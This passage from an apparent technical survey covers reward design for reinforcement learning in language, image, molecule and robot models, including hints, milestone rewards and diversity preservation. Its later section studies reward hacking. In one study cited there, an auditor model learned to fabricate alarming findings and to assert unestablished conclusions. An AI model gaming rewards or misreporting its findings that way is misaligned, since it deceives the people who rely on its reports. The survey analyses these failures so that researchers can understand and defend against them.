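where φ(s) counts the milestones reached by state s.

Simple partial credit can favour an answer that reaches many milestones but never finishes. To prevent this, the milestone reward gives a later result credit for all the results that lead to it. It also gives a correct final answer full credit whatever route it took, so an answer that uses route B loses nothing if the reference uses route A. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy can always reach the correct answer, the policies with the highest milestone reward are exactly those with the highest ordinary reward.

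The condition matters for problems that the model cannot fully master. Suppose a problem has ten milestones, each worth one point. One policy reliably follows the reference through nine of them but always fails at the last. Another takes a different route and solves the problem half the time, but otherwise reaches no milestones. The first policy averages 9 points and the second averages 5, although only the second ever solves the problem. Failed attempts at the second route also earn nothing for steps that are missing from the reference, so early training favors the reference's method.

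The argument for exponential savings concerns the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average gradient divided by its random variation. Suppose a solution has n steps, and the policy gets each one right with probability p given the earlier results.

1. With a reward only for the final answer, an attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. The average gradient is proportional to pⁿ, but its standard deviation is proportional to √pⁿ, because most attempts contribute nothing and a few contribute a lot.
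2. The ratio is therefore about p^(n/2). The number of attempts needed for a reliable update grows as one over the square of the ratio, or p⁻ⁿ.
3. If every attempt earns the fraction of milestones it reaches, the ratio falls only as 1/√n under suitable conditions, so the number of attempts grows in proportion to n.
4. If each segment earns its own reward, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n under similar conditions, and when the steps are independent of each other, it can even rise with n.

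If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.7, the model solves a five-step problem about once in 6 attempts and a 50-step problem about once in 56 million. Under the third rule, the 50-step problem needs only about ten times as many attempts as the five-step problem.

The saving depends on each step being fairly likely by itself. If B is rare because it requires one unusual idea with a probability of one in a billion, rewarding the earlier steps helps the policy reach the point where it needs the idea but does not make the idea more likely. Milestones therefore help more with long solutions than with surprising ones. Sun and colleagues' partial-credit warm-up had a similar limit on the Prepend puzzles.

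In synthetic tasks, milestone rewards outperformed final-answer rewards by a wider margin as problems got longer. On mathematics problems with success rates close to zero, Fu and colleagues report that training on final answers made no progress, while milestone rewards improved both the success rate and pass@k when the model had more tokens for its answers. The model never saw a reference during training, so it doesn't need one afterwards.

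### When a hint is worth its cost

Adding a hint to the prompt can make an otherwise unlikely idea probable. *QuestA* (2025) puts part of a solution after the problem and asks the model to finish it. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that if correct answers have a probability below δ, a run of about 1/δ samples has a constant chance of never updating the policy. If the hint raises that probability to δ′, some algorithm needs only about 1/δ′ samples.

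Hinted attempts use computation that could have gone to ordinary ones. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, ask when this trade makes a success more likely. Let p be the chance that an ordinary attempt succeeds, and s the chance that a hinted attempt succeeds after the ordinary ones have failed. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ᴷ(1 − s)ᴹ with K ordinary and M hinted attempts, and (1 − p)ᴷ⁺ᴹ if all K + M are ordinary. Both expressions contain the factor (1 − p)ᴷ, so hints make at least one success more likely exactly when s > p, that is, when a hinted attempt is more likely to succeed than an ordinary one.

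Suppose the second prompt gets eight attempts, and a hint that mentions B's main idea raises the success rate from 0.1% to 20%:

| Eight attempts on the second prompt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All without a hint | 0.8% |
| Four without, four with a good hint (s = 20%) | 59.2% |
| Four without, four with a misleading hint (s = 0.05%) | 0.6% |

At the puzzle experiments' threshold of about 35 successful groups, the good hint would reduce the groups needed from about 4,400 to 59.

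The condition concerns the chance of any success, so a hint that fails it can still improve mode coverage. On the first prompt, ordinary attempts succeed 10.1% of the time, nearly always with A. A hint towards B that succeeds 5% of the time fails the condition, and using it for four of the eight attempts lowers the chance of at least one success from 57% to 47%. But if all the hint's successes use B, it raises the chance of seeing B from 0.8% to 19%. A developer who wants both methods should accept that trade-off.

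Phan and colleagues' method, Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization (RGPO), does not make this exchange. It reveals more of the reference solution after a round in which every ordinary attempt fails, and less after a round with a success. With four ordinary attempts per round, hints tend to fade once the success rate exceeds 1 − 2^(−1/4), about 16%, because most rounds then include a success. RGPO also keeps a hinted answer only if its reward is higher than that of every ordinary attempt. Once an ordinary attempt solves the first prompt with A, a hinted answer that uses B earns no higher reward, so RGPO discards it.

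Hints from several teachers may not supply a second method either. MagicBeanStalk had at least two verified solution outlines for 43 problems, and the outlines agreed or were compatible for 91% of them.

A model can write its own hints instead of getting them from a stronger model. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this with abstract hints, used only on problems where every attempt has failed, although hints from a teacher help more. *LatentRevise*, by Guo, Han and colleagues, starts from a failed attempt and uses the known answer to revise it. A checker for mathematics usually has the final answer already, so methods like these can add little or no outside information to what ordinary training uses.

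### Moving a guided success into the unguided policy

Training on a success with a hint teaches the model to solve the problem with that hint. People will use the model without the hint, so training has to raise the probability of the answer y given the original prompt x alone. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest method is to train on hinted and ordinary prompts together and rely on shared weights to carry what the model learns with hints over to prompts without them. *POPE* does this with partial solutions as hints and gets modest gains on competition problems without hints. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that POPE scored 53.1% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 82.6% with sixteen, compared with 49.6% and 81.4% for GRPO. On HMMT 2025, another competition, POPE scored 37.8% and 67.5%, compared with 31.0% and 63.8% for GRPO.

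PSRA corrects for the difference between the two prompts. It multiplies the update for each guided answer by

w(y) = π(y | x) / π(y | x, instruction)

With an exact correction, the average of w(y) times any quantity over guided answers equals the average of that quantity over ordinary answers. If an instruction raises the probability of B from 0.1% to 20%, B appears 200 times as often, but each appearance counts for 1/200 as much. For the same advantages, the average update is no larger, only less noisy, because it comes from many small contributions instead of a few large ones. PSRA changes this balance by limiting extreme weights, but a strict correction would work against the purpose of finding an answer the policy rarely gives.

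RGPO omits the correction and raises log π(y | x) directly, treating the hinted answer as a training example for the original prompt. In the toy model from the earlier sections, with a step size of 1, four such updates raise the probability of B on the second prompt from 0.1% to 61%. The exact policy gradient would take about 500 updates to reach 50%. Phan and colleagues prove more generally that, for a policy with two responses, expected training time grows as log(1/p₀) with good hints and at least as 1/p₀ without them, where p₀ is the initial success rate.

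They also built a simulation in which the transfer could go wrong. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, drawn from eight types that recurred across problems. The reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight types, and a full reference also revealed the final answer.

| Training method | Accuracy on new hard problems, without hints |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
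| Imitating the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| Training with the full reference always in view | About 1%, the level of chance |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

The model that always saw the full reference learned to copy the answer from it. The same thing happened with a real vision-language model, which soon earned high training rewards with answers of only a few tokens and then did poorly without the reference. Imitation failed because it also taught the reference's mistakes. RGPO avoided both problems by keeping only correct answers that the policy had written itself. It needed an average of just 7.4 per run because the same decisions recurred often.

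Real problems share less, and the results are more mixed. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and compared RGPO with several earlier ways of using hints. HINT gives abstract advice, and BREAD starts attempts from the beginning of an expert's solution. The table gives average accuracy without hints, mostly from single attempts:

| Training method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
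| Base model | 16.1% | 28.3% |
| GRPO | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| QuestA | 19.5% | 28.6% |
| BREAD | 20.6% | 28.8% |
| HINT | 21.8% | 29.9% |
| RGPO | 26.8% | 32.2% |

QuestA did no better than GRPO on mathematics here, so more successes during training do not ensure a better model. RGPO's lead is large, but it was measured mostly by single-attempt accuracy, which can't show whether the trained model solves problems that its base model would have missed in hundreds of attempts.

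Transfer can also fail when a guided answer quotes a result from the hint without deriving it. RGPO's filter accepts such an answer because it checks only the final result. The answer makes little sense without the hint, and training on it may teach the model to state results it cannot justify. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) interleaves the model's own reasoning with the expert solution before reinforcement learning starts, to try to keep the training text closer to what the model would write.

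The guidance can also stop working too soon. Cui and colleagues tracked the effect of each strategy instruction during ordinary training. The models gradually began using some strategies without being instructed to, but they stopped responding to other instructions before learning the strategies they described. PSRA therefore continues to train the model a little on the instructed prompts, so that rare strategies remain available until the model has learned to use them without instructions.

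### Is discovery with a hint still discovery?

Hint-guided training can be seen as teaching, because the hint supplies decisive information that the policy's own samples lack. It avoids Foster and colleagues' lower bound only because of this outside information. The policy may also learn little beyond the particular solution, like a student who memorises a proof. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, a teacher's derivation raised success from 12% to 59% on the problems it covered, but did not help with neighbouring problems.

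These methods appear to help the policy discover solutions that it could not have copied. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, the trained model solved 99.5% of new problems even though the reference was wrong about three of the eight types of decision. The model must have found the correct decisions for those three types by trial and reward. With milestone rewards, the policy is never given the reference and can earn full credit for a solution that the reference does not contain. Strategy prompts add even less outside information, because Cui and colleagues took the strategies from the model's own answers.

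One way to divide the credit for a first success between a hint and the policy's own sampling is to measure, in bits, how unlikely the success was. B's probability of 0.001 on the second prompt corresponds to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A hint that raises the probability to 0.2 supplies log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and the policy's own sampling supplies the remaining 2.3. By this measure, a hint supplies almost all the bits if it is a complete worked solution, and almost none if it is short and leaves s only slightly above p. The measure doesn't cover the later reinforcement learning that makes the solution reliable and perhaps extends it to other problems.

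The definition of discovery used so far allows help from any source, as long as the trained model works without it. That is the right standard for a developer who wants to know what a model can now do, because sampling the base model would not have revealed the ability, wherever the help came from. A claim that reward alone can find rare modes needs a stricter definition. That definition would exclude Cai and colleagues' gains, because a teacher wrote solutions to 20 problems in each cycle. It would include the graph-search result, where the model never saw a solution, although someone still had to know which easier problems would lead to the hard ones.

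## Do image, molecule and robot models face the same problem?

Image and robot models lose modes under policy-gradient training much as language models do. For molecule models, the more pressing problem is often finding good designs to which the base model assigns little probability. Many of these models generate by gradual denoising, which changes how a policy gradient works and gives developers some tools that text models lack. Most of the methods below keep or strengthen modes that the base model already produces, and there is less evidence that any of them finds new ones.

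### Each denoising step as an action

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns data into random noise. A flow-matching model does the same with a simpler path. Training mixes a real example x₀ with Gaussian noise ε, so that x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and a network learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀ at which the mixture changes. To generate, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until it reaches a finished image, molecule or robot movement at t = 0.

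Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreNet*, describe how a policy gradient fits this process:

1. The state consists of the current noisy sample, the time t and the prompt.
2. The action is the next, slightly less noisy sample. The policy draws it from a bell curve around the network's prediction μ_θ, so the next sample is μ_θ + a·z, where z is random noise and a sets its size.
3. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished image gets a score.
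4. GRPO turns that score into an advantage and gives the same advantage to every step that led to the image.

The log-probability of a step is −‖a·z‖²/(2a²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the prediction μ_θ is z/a. The update therefore moves each prediction in the direction of the noise sampled at that step if the image has a positive advantage, and in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

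A flow model normally takes its steps without randomness, so it can explore only by varying the starting noise, and its steps have no usable probabilities. Flow-GRPO, a widely used method for such models, solves both problems by adding noise at every step. But more noise doesn't necessarily improve exploration. Li and colleagues trained a second network to set which parts of the sample get more noise, and rewarded it when the scores within a group of images varied more. On GenEval2, which tests whether an image satisfies the requests in its prompt, the average score over three runs rose from 0.50 with Flow-GRPO to 0.57. When they instead raised the noise evenly to the same average level, a single run scored 0.44. They did not count modes, so the gain in reward doesn't show that better-directed noise reaches rarer kinds of image.

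The KL penalty also takes a different form. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually penalise the squared difference between the new and the pretrained velocities. With the right weighting, this equals the KL divergence between whole denoising paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. The penalty can therefore discourage new denoising paths that lead to the same images.

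### What changes when outputs are continuous

An exact image has probability zero in a continuous space, so we use probability density instead. A mode is a region, and its probability depends on its size as well as its density. The tilted target distribution from the earlier sections still applies, but size now affects the split between equally good modes. Suppose two reward peaks have the same height and the same base density, but one is a tenth as wide as the other. With a small β, the target gives the narrow peak about a hundredth as much probability as the wide one in two dimensions, and about a thousandth as much in three.

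If the reward has a single highest point, then as β approaches zero, the target approaches a Dirac delta, which puts all its probability at that point.

Methods that count repeated outcomes also need adapting, because no two generated images are exactly alike. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) studies a density-based correction for this case.

Many rewards in these fields have a usable gradient. If a neural network or a differentiable physics program scores a molecule, its gradient shows which small changes to the molecule would raise the score. Training can then move towards better outputs that the policy has not yet sampled. But a gradient is local, so it doesn't help training find a separate peak across a flat or low-reward region. Some rewards, such as the size of an image file after compression, have no useful gradient.

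In molecular design, a region of low density may contain valid molecules that were missing from the training data, or arrangements of atoms that cannot exist. The two cannot be distinguished by density alone, so exploration needs a separate validity check.

### Diversity collapse in image models

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, on rewards that predict human preferences. They also tested their remedy, DRIFT, which changes three parts of GRPO.

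When sampling, DRIFT generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt. It finds the image with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours and trains only on that image and those neighbours. This removes images with outlying rewards, which would otherwise sharpen the policy quickly.

DRIFT adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt. The noise is largest in the early denoising steps, which determine the overall layout, and fades later so that the details still match the prompt. The noise increased diversity when added during training, but not when added only at test time.

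The reward includes a bonus of γd(next) − d(current) at each denoising step, where d measures how much an image differs from the others in its group and γ is a discount factor. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total bonus over T steps is γᵀd(x₀), and training only has to compute d for the finished images. An upper limit on the bonus keeps the policy from producing strange, low-quality images to increase diversity.

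Liu and colleagues state a theorem that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but their formula for the total contradicts it. The total depends on the finished image, so an image with slightly lower reward and higher diversity can score higher overall. The usual theorem about such bonuses requires d to have the same final value whatever the policy produces.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the PickScore reward. DreamSim and CLIP diversity measure how much images differ, each using its own neural network. Recall estimates how much of the base model's range the trained model still covers, and the Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct images.

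| Training method | Reward | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 79 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 37 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 44 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 44 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 42 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 45 |

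Nabla-GFlowNet aims to sample from the tilted target distribution, and GARDO is mainly a defence against reward hacking. DRIFT reached a much higher reward than any of the others and kept at least as much diversity. Measured by DreamSim, DRIFT avoided about half of the diversity loss under GRPO, but it also used DreamSim in training. By the other three measures, it avoided only 12–20%. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DreamSim diversity was 0.65 for the base model, 0.38 after GRPO and 0.47 after DRIFT.

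DRIFT's sampling rule may also hinder the learning of rare modes, because it can discard an image that scores far above the rest of its group as an outlier. Such an image may be the first success that other methods try to obtain. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models learned fastest when trained on the images with the most varied rewards. They measured how quickly scores improved, whereas Liu and colleagues measured diversity at equal reward. The two findings are compatible if varied rewards speed up learning but reduce diversity.

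Passaro and colleagues add a term to each image's reward that depends on the whole set of generated images. One version rewards an image for differing from the others in its group, and another penalises a mismatch between the set and the base model's images. At equal reward, diversity was up to 29% higher than with a KL penalty alone. If a model has already collapsed, a KL penalty can bring lost modes back, but *ReNFT* (2026) notes that the penalty also limits the reward the model can reach.

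### Exploring the region that the base model has learned

Realistic images and molecules occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible outputs. In *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models*, De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to spread its samples as evenly as possible over the part of that region it has learned. They do this by maximising the samples' entropy, the average of −log p(x), where p is the model's density.

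If the current density is p, the best small change is to favour samples with a high −log p(x), in other words those that the model finds surprising. Nobody can easily compute p(x) for a large diffusion model. But fine-tuning methods that use the reward's gradient don't need p(x) itself. They need only the gradient of −log p(x), which is the negative of the score function, and a diffusion model learns the score function in order to remove noise. The algorithm, S-MEME, therefore repeats two steps:

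1. Take the negative score of the current model as the gradient of the reward.
2. Fine-tune the model with that gradient and a KL penalty of weight α towards the current model, then use the result as the current model in the next round.

One ideal round turns the density p(x) into the tilted target, which is proportional to p(x)e^(−log p(x)/α), or p(x)^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2, a 100-fold difference in density between two regions falls to 10-fold after one round, 3.2-fold after two and 1.8-fold after three. With α = 1, the exponent is zero, so a single round makes the density uniform.

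The proof that a single round is enough assumes that the model's score is exact and that the fine-tuning finds the exact optimum. De Santi and colleagues also prove a more realistic result for repeated rounds. If each round makes errors, the distribution still converges to the one with maximum entropy, under these conditions:

- The systematic error of the fine-tuning goes to zero, fast enough relative to the step sizes 1/αₖ, and the random errors remain limited.
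- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- Every model stays within the same region of outputs, and at least one of them covers all of it.

The guaranteed rate is extremely slow. The error bound falls roughly as 1/log log k, where k is the number of rounds, and log log k is only about 2.6 after a million rounds. The experiments used three or four rounds, so the theorem gives little information about them. In a two-dimensional example, four rounds made the samples visibly more even. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "A creative architecture.", three rounds moved the images away from the base model's, but their CLIP score, which measures how well they match the prompt, fell from 22.3 to 19.9.

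Even a perfect result would raise the density of rare bad outputs along with rare good ones, because it would treat everything the base model can generate as equally desirable. It also could not produce anything outside the base model's range. In *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data*, De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) add a validity checker, such as a program that checks atomic bonds. On a molecular design task, their method increased the variety of three-dimensional shapes while preserving validity.

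A checker can only test designs that the model generates, so expansion has to happen in stages. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) shows in a Gaussian example that ordinary sampling can be exponentially unlikely to produce the frontier designs from which the next stage could start. Its method therefore steers sampling towards valid ones. Language models face the same obstacle when correct answers are rare.

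### Optimising the whole distribution

Average reward and entropy are two of many quantities that depend on a model's whole distribution. A chemist who will synthesise only the best few molecules cares more about the top of the reward distribution than about its average. *Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that can optimise a wide range of such quantities. The algorithm maximises F(p) − αD(p, p_base), where F measures how desirable the distribution p is, D measures its distance from the base model's distribution, and α sets the weight on that distance.

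In each round, the algorithm calculates how F − αD would change if each kind of output became slightly more common, then uses that change as an ordinary reward in KL-penalised fine-tuning. If the objective is entropy, this is the same as S-MEME. When the objective is concave and every step is exact, the gap to the best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/K after K rounds. With errors or a non-concave objective, training is only guaranteed to approach a point where no small change helps, which may be a local optimum.

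In the molecule experiment, the base model was FlowMol, and the reward was the negative of a molecule's calculated energy. Flow Density Control optimized the reward of the best 0.2% of molecules, while Adjoint Matching, a standard method, optimized the average reward. Flow Density Control had a lower average reward than Adjoint Matching (27.5 versus 29.1), but its best 0.2% had a higher average (41.8 versus 39.7).

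Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, show that for this kind of objective, one round of fine-tuning is enough. The average of the top share 1 − q of rewards can be written as

min over t of { t + average of [R(x) − t]₊ / (1 − q) }

where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. Their method first uses samples from the base model to find the best threshold t\*. It then fine-tunes once, with the reward [R(x) − t\*]₊/(1 − q), so only outputs above the threshold earn anything.

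Suppose that in the running example B earns 1.5, A earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and that the objective is the average of the top 10% of rewards, with a KL weight of 0.1. The formula's target raises B from 0.1% to 10%, just enough to fill the top tenth, and leaves the ratio between A and wrong answers unchanged. A then has 9% and wrong answers have 81%. The earlier target for average reward, with the same KL weight, gave B 59.7% and almost eliminated wrong answers. The tail objective therefore reliably produces some excellent outputs but doesn't improve the rest. If A and B earned the same reward, the tail objective would keep their ratio at 100 to 1.

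Wang and colleagues tested the method on a version of FlowMol trained on drug-like molecules, again with the negative energy as the reward:

| Training method | Fine-tuning runs | Average reward | Average of the top 10% | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 21.9 | 161.5 ± 10.6 | 87.4% |
| Adjoint Matching | 1 | 29.8 | 167.1 ± 7.2 | 78.3% |
| Flow Density Control | 3 | 29.7 | 172.5 ± 11.8 | 82.7% |
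| Tail-aware fine-tuning | 1 | 27.1 | 183.4 ± 15.8 | 85.7% |

The tail-aware method had the highest average for the top 10%, with a third as much training as Flow Density Control, and it produced fewer invalid molecules than the other two methods. However, the uncertainty ranges for the top 10% overlap. The tail-aware method's best molecule scored 5,059, and one such molecule would add about 30 to the top-10% average of a run with 2,000 samples. That score is more than 180 times the average, so it may reflect a failure of the energy calculation rather than an exceptional molecule.

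None of these molecule results shows that mode coverage improved, because a model could fill its top 10% with small variations on one design. In MARA's experiments, the number of structurally separate groups of molecules did not increase.

### Keeping several robot behaviours

A robot can often complete a task in several ways, for example by grasping a cup from the left or the right. A diffusion policy learns from human or computer-generated demonstrations to turn random noise into the robot's next actions, and different noise can lead to different behaviours. But a policy can lose modes even before reinforcement learning starts. In one test from *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), each of the ten ordinary diffusion policies settled on a single way of acting, which depended on the random seed.

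Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, start from policies that still have several behaviours. Their method finds those behaviours without human labels and then protects them:

1. At the start of each attempt, the algorithm draws a random label z, such as a number from 1 to 4. A steering network uses the label to choose the noise that goes into the frozen pretrained policy.
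2. A second network, q, tries to guess the label from the robot's situation s. The steering network earns a reward of log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of guessing the label by chance.
3. Once different labels produce recognisably different behaviours, the reward for the task is added to the reward for distinguishability.

With four labels, the reward is log 4, or 1.39, for a confident correct guess and zero for a guess at chance level. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and situations, so it also measures how many behaviours the method has found. In a simple navigation test, the average reward was 0.00 for a policy with one behaviour, 0.58 for two and 1.06 for four.

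Longhini and colleagues added this reward to several ways of fine-tuning simulated robots. Direct fine-tuning changes the policy's own weights, a residual policy adds small corrections to its actions, and steering changes only the noise that goes in. The table counts a mode as covered if the robot succeeds in at least 80% of its attempts with that behaviour, averaged over three seeds:

| Task and fine-tuning method | Success without mode discovery | Modes covered | Success with mode discovery | Modes covered |
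|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object, residual | 100% | 1 of 2 | 99% | 2 of 2 |
| Lifting an object, direct | 99% | 1 of 2 | 99% | 1 of 2 |
| Avoiding obstacles, steering | 100% | 2 of 24 | 100% | 10 of 24 |
| Avoiding obstacles, direct | 100% | 6.3 of 24 | 94% | 9.7 of 24 |
| Four-legged walking, steering | 100% | 1 of 4 | 97% | 3.7 of 4 |
| Kitchen tasks, steering | 99% | 1 of 24 | 82% | 2.3 of 24 |

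Ordinary fine-tuning often reached near-perfect success with a single behaviour, so the success rate alone would not have shown that other behaviours were lost. Mode discovery usually reduced this loss, but it did not help direct fine-tuning on the lifting task. The pretrained policy covered 20 of the 24 modes on the obstacle task, and the best result kept only half of them. Longhini and colleagues suggest that shorter routes earned more reward there, which would favour some modes over others.

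On the walking task, a residual policy without mode discovery also covered 3.7 of the 4 modes, probably because small corrections leave the original behaviours mostly intact. Steering with an entropy bonus or a general novelty bonus covered only one mode. The mode-discovery reward seems to work better because it favours behaviour that stays recognisable over a whole attempt, which random variation in single actions does not produce.

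The method can only find behaviours that the pretrained policy already produces for some choice of noise. It also rewards behaviours for being easy to tell apart, whether or not the differences matter to a user.

### A test with eight known peaks

Researchers usually don't know how many good modes an image or molecule model should cover, but in a synthetic test they can choose the number. In *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) started with a model that generates points from a two-dimensional bell curve and fine-tuned it with a reward that has eight separate peaks. If the peaks should be equally probable, full coverage means that about 125 of 1,000 samples land on each peak, give or take 10 or so, with almost none in between.

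Each update in their method moves the model's distribution towards a reward-weighted target, with a penalty on the squared distance that samples travel. The method does not use a policy gradient. After 25,000 iterations, the points formed eight distinct clusters. The three baselines were training on the best samples, weighting samples by reward, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse samples. They typically produced a continuous ring through the peaks or missed some of the peaks.

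Hwang and colleagues present this result only as pictures, without counting the points on each peak, and they did not include GRPO or any other policy-gradient method in the comparison. The peaks surround the centre of the starting distribution symmetrically, so the test also leaves out the large differences in starting probability that cause much of the mode loss in real models. Nor did the test vary how rare the peaks were initially, although this would be easy to do in two dimensions. A standard bell curve in two dimensions puts 13.5% of its points more than 2 units from the centre, 0.03% more than 4 units away, and about 15 in a billion more than 6 units away. The method estimates its target by reweighting the current model's own samples, so it would have almost no samples to reweight for a peak 6 units away.

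## What can go wrong when training moves far from the base model?

A high-reward output that the base model almost never produces may be a valuable discovery, or it may result from an error in the reward. A policy gradient treats the two alike because the reward is its only information about quality. Errors are also more likely far from the base model, because reward models are usually trained on comparisons of outputs from existing models, which include few examples from the modes those models rarely produce.

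Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered it in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. Their first two rewards scored each investigation on its own, one by how concerning its findings were and the other by a pass-or-fail check on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep false alarms rare.

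### An exploit in the running example

Suppose the first prompt of the running example has a third mode, E, which gives a wrong answer in a form that the checker accepts. The base model produces E with probability 0.0001. If E earns a reward of 1, as A and B do, the target distribution for a small β gives it about 0.1%. A target like MARA's gives the same probability to every output above a reward threshold. If we treat each mode as a single output, A, B and E get a third each. This raises B from about 1% to 33%, but it also raises E from about 0.1% to 33%, so the share of correct answers falls from 99.9% to 67%.

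The damage is greater if the checker overrates the exploit. The table shows the ordinary target distribution when E earns 1.5:

| KL weight | Correct (A or B) | Exploit E | Other wrong answers | Average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 93.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 0.95 |
| β = 0.1 | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.04% | 1.06 |
| β = 0.05 | 4.4% | 95.6% | ~0% | 1.48 |

A developer who watched only the measured reward would choose the last row. However, these rows show the results of perfect optimisation. Ordinary training may miss the exploit E for the same reason it misses a good rare mode such as B, since only about one in 1,250 groups of eight samples contains E. A general novelty bonus makes both easier to find, whereas a hint describing B's main idea makes B more likely without doing the same for E.

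### What a KL penalty does and does not prevent

In the table, a strong penalty keeps the exploit rare. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an output becomes, so a large enough error in the reward can outweigh it. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than it is.

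Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the chance of a score above t under the base model is 1/t³, and the highest scores are all errors. A policy could copy the base model 99% of the time and otherwise sample only outputs that score above 10,000. This would raise its average score by at least 100 or so, with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.22. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 100.

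With heavy-tailed scores, the sum ζ in the formula for the target distribution is infinite for every penalty strength β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't cause this problem, because their errors are bounded. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty leads to better outputs. Exploit E violates the independence condition because its extra reward comes only with a wrong answer. It therefore dominates the target at β = 0.05 although its error is small.

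In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) conclude that a KL penalty mainly changes how long reward hacking takes to appear in image models. Models trained with rewards that predict human preferences kept returning to the same styles and colours. Those trained with GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number and arrangement, often left out the background. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed qualitatively similar hacking.

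An idealised calculation gives the same result. Under the natural gradient with a KL penalty, the policy after training time t is proportional to

π_ref(y) e^(c(t)R(y)), where c(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β

Without the penalty, c(t) = t. Both runs pass through the same series of distributions, but the penalised run moves more slowly and stops at c = 1/β. If the two runs have the same average reward, they have reached the same distribution and produce the same exploits equally often. On this account, a uniform penalty has about the same effect as stopping early. Real training doesn't follow this path exactly. Liang and colleagues also support their comparison with a description of the images rather than measurements.

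Adding a human-preference score to the GenEval reward worked better, and the images kept their backgrounds for longer. Reward hacking could still take over if training continued long enough, so the paper also recommends early stopping.

### Penalising only doubtful outputs

A uniform penalty also holds back outputs whose high scores are correct. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only where other reward models disagree with the main one. For each image in a batch, they calculate

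doubt = w(main reward) − average of w(other rewards)

where w is the share of the batch that the image beats under a given reward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the main reward but only 30% and 40% on two others. Its doubt is 0.60, and it probably gets a penalty. An image that beats 95%, 85% and 90% has a doubt of 0.075 and is free to become more likely. He and colleagues found that penalising the most doubtful 10% or so of images was enough.

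GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the two have moved too far apart, or after a set number of steps. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good images that look different from the rest.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. HPSv3 and PickScore predict human preferences and played no part in training:

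| Training method | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

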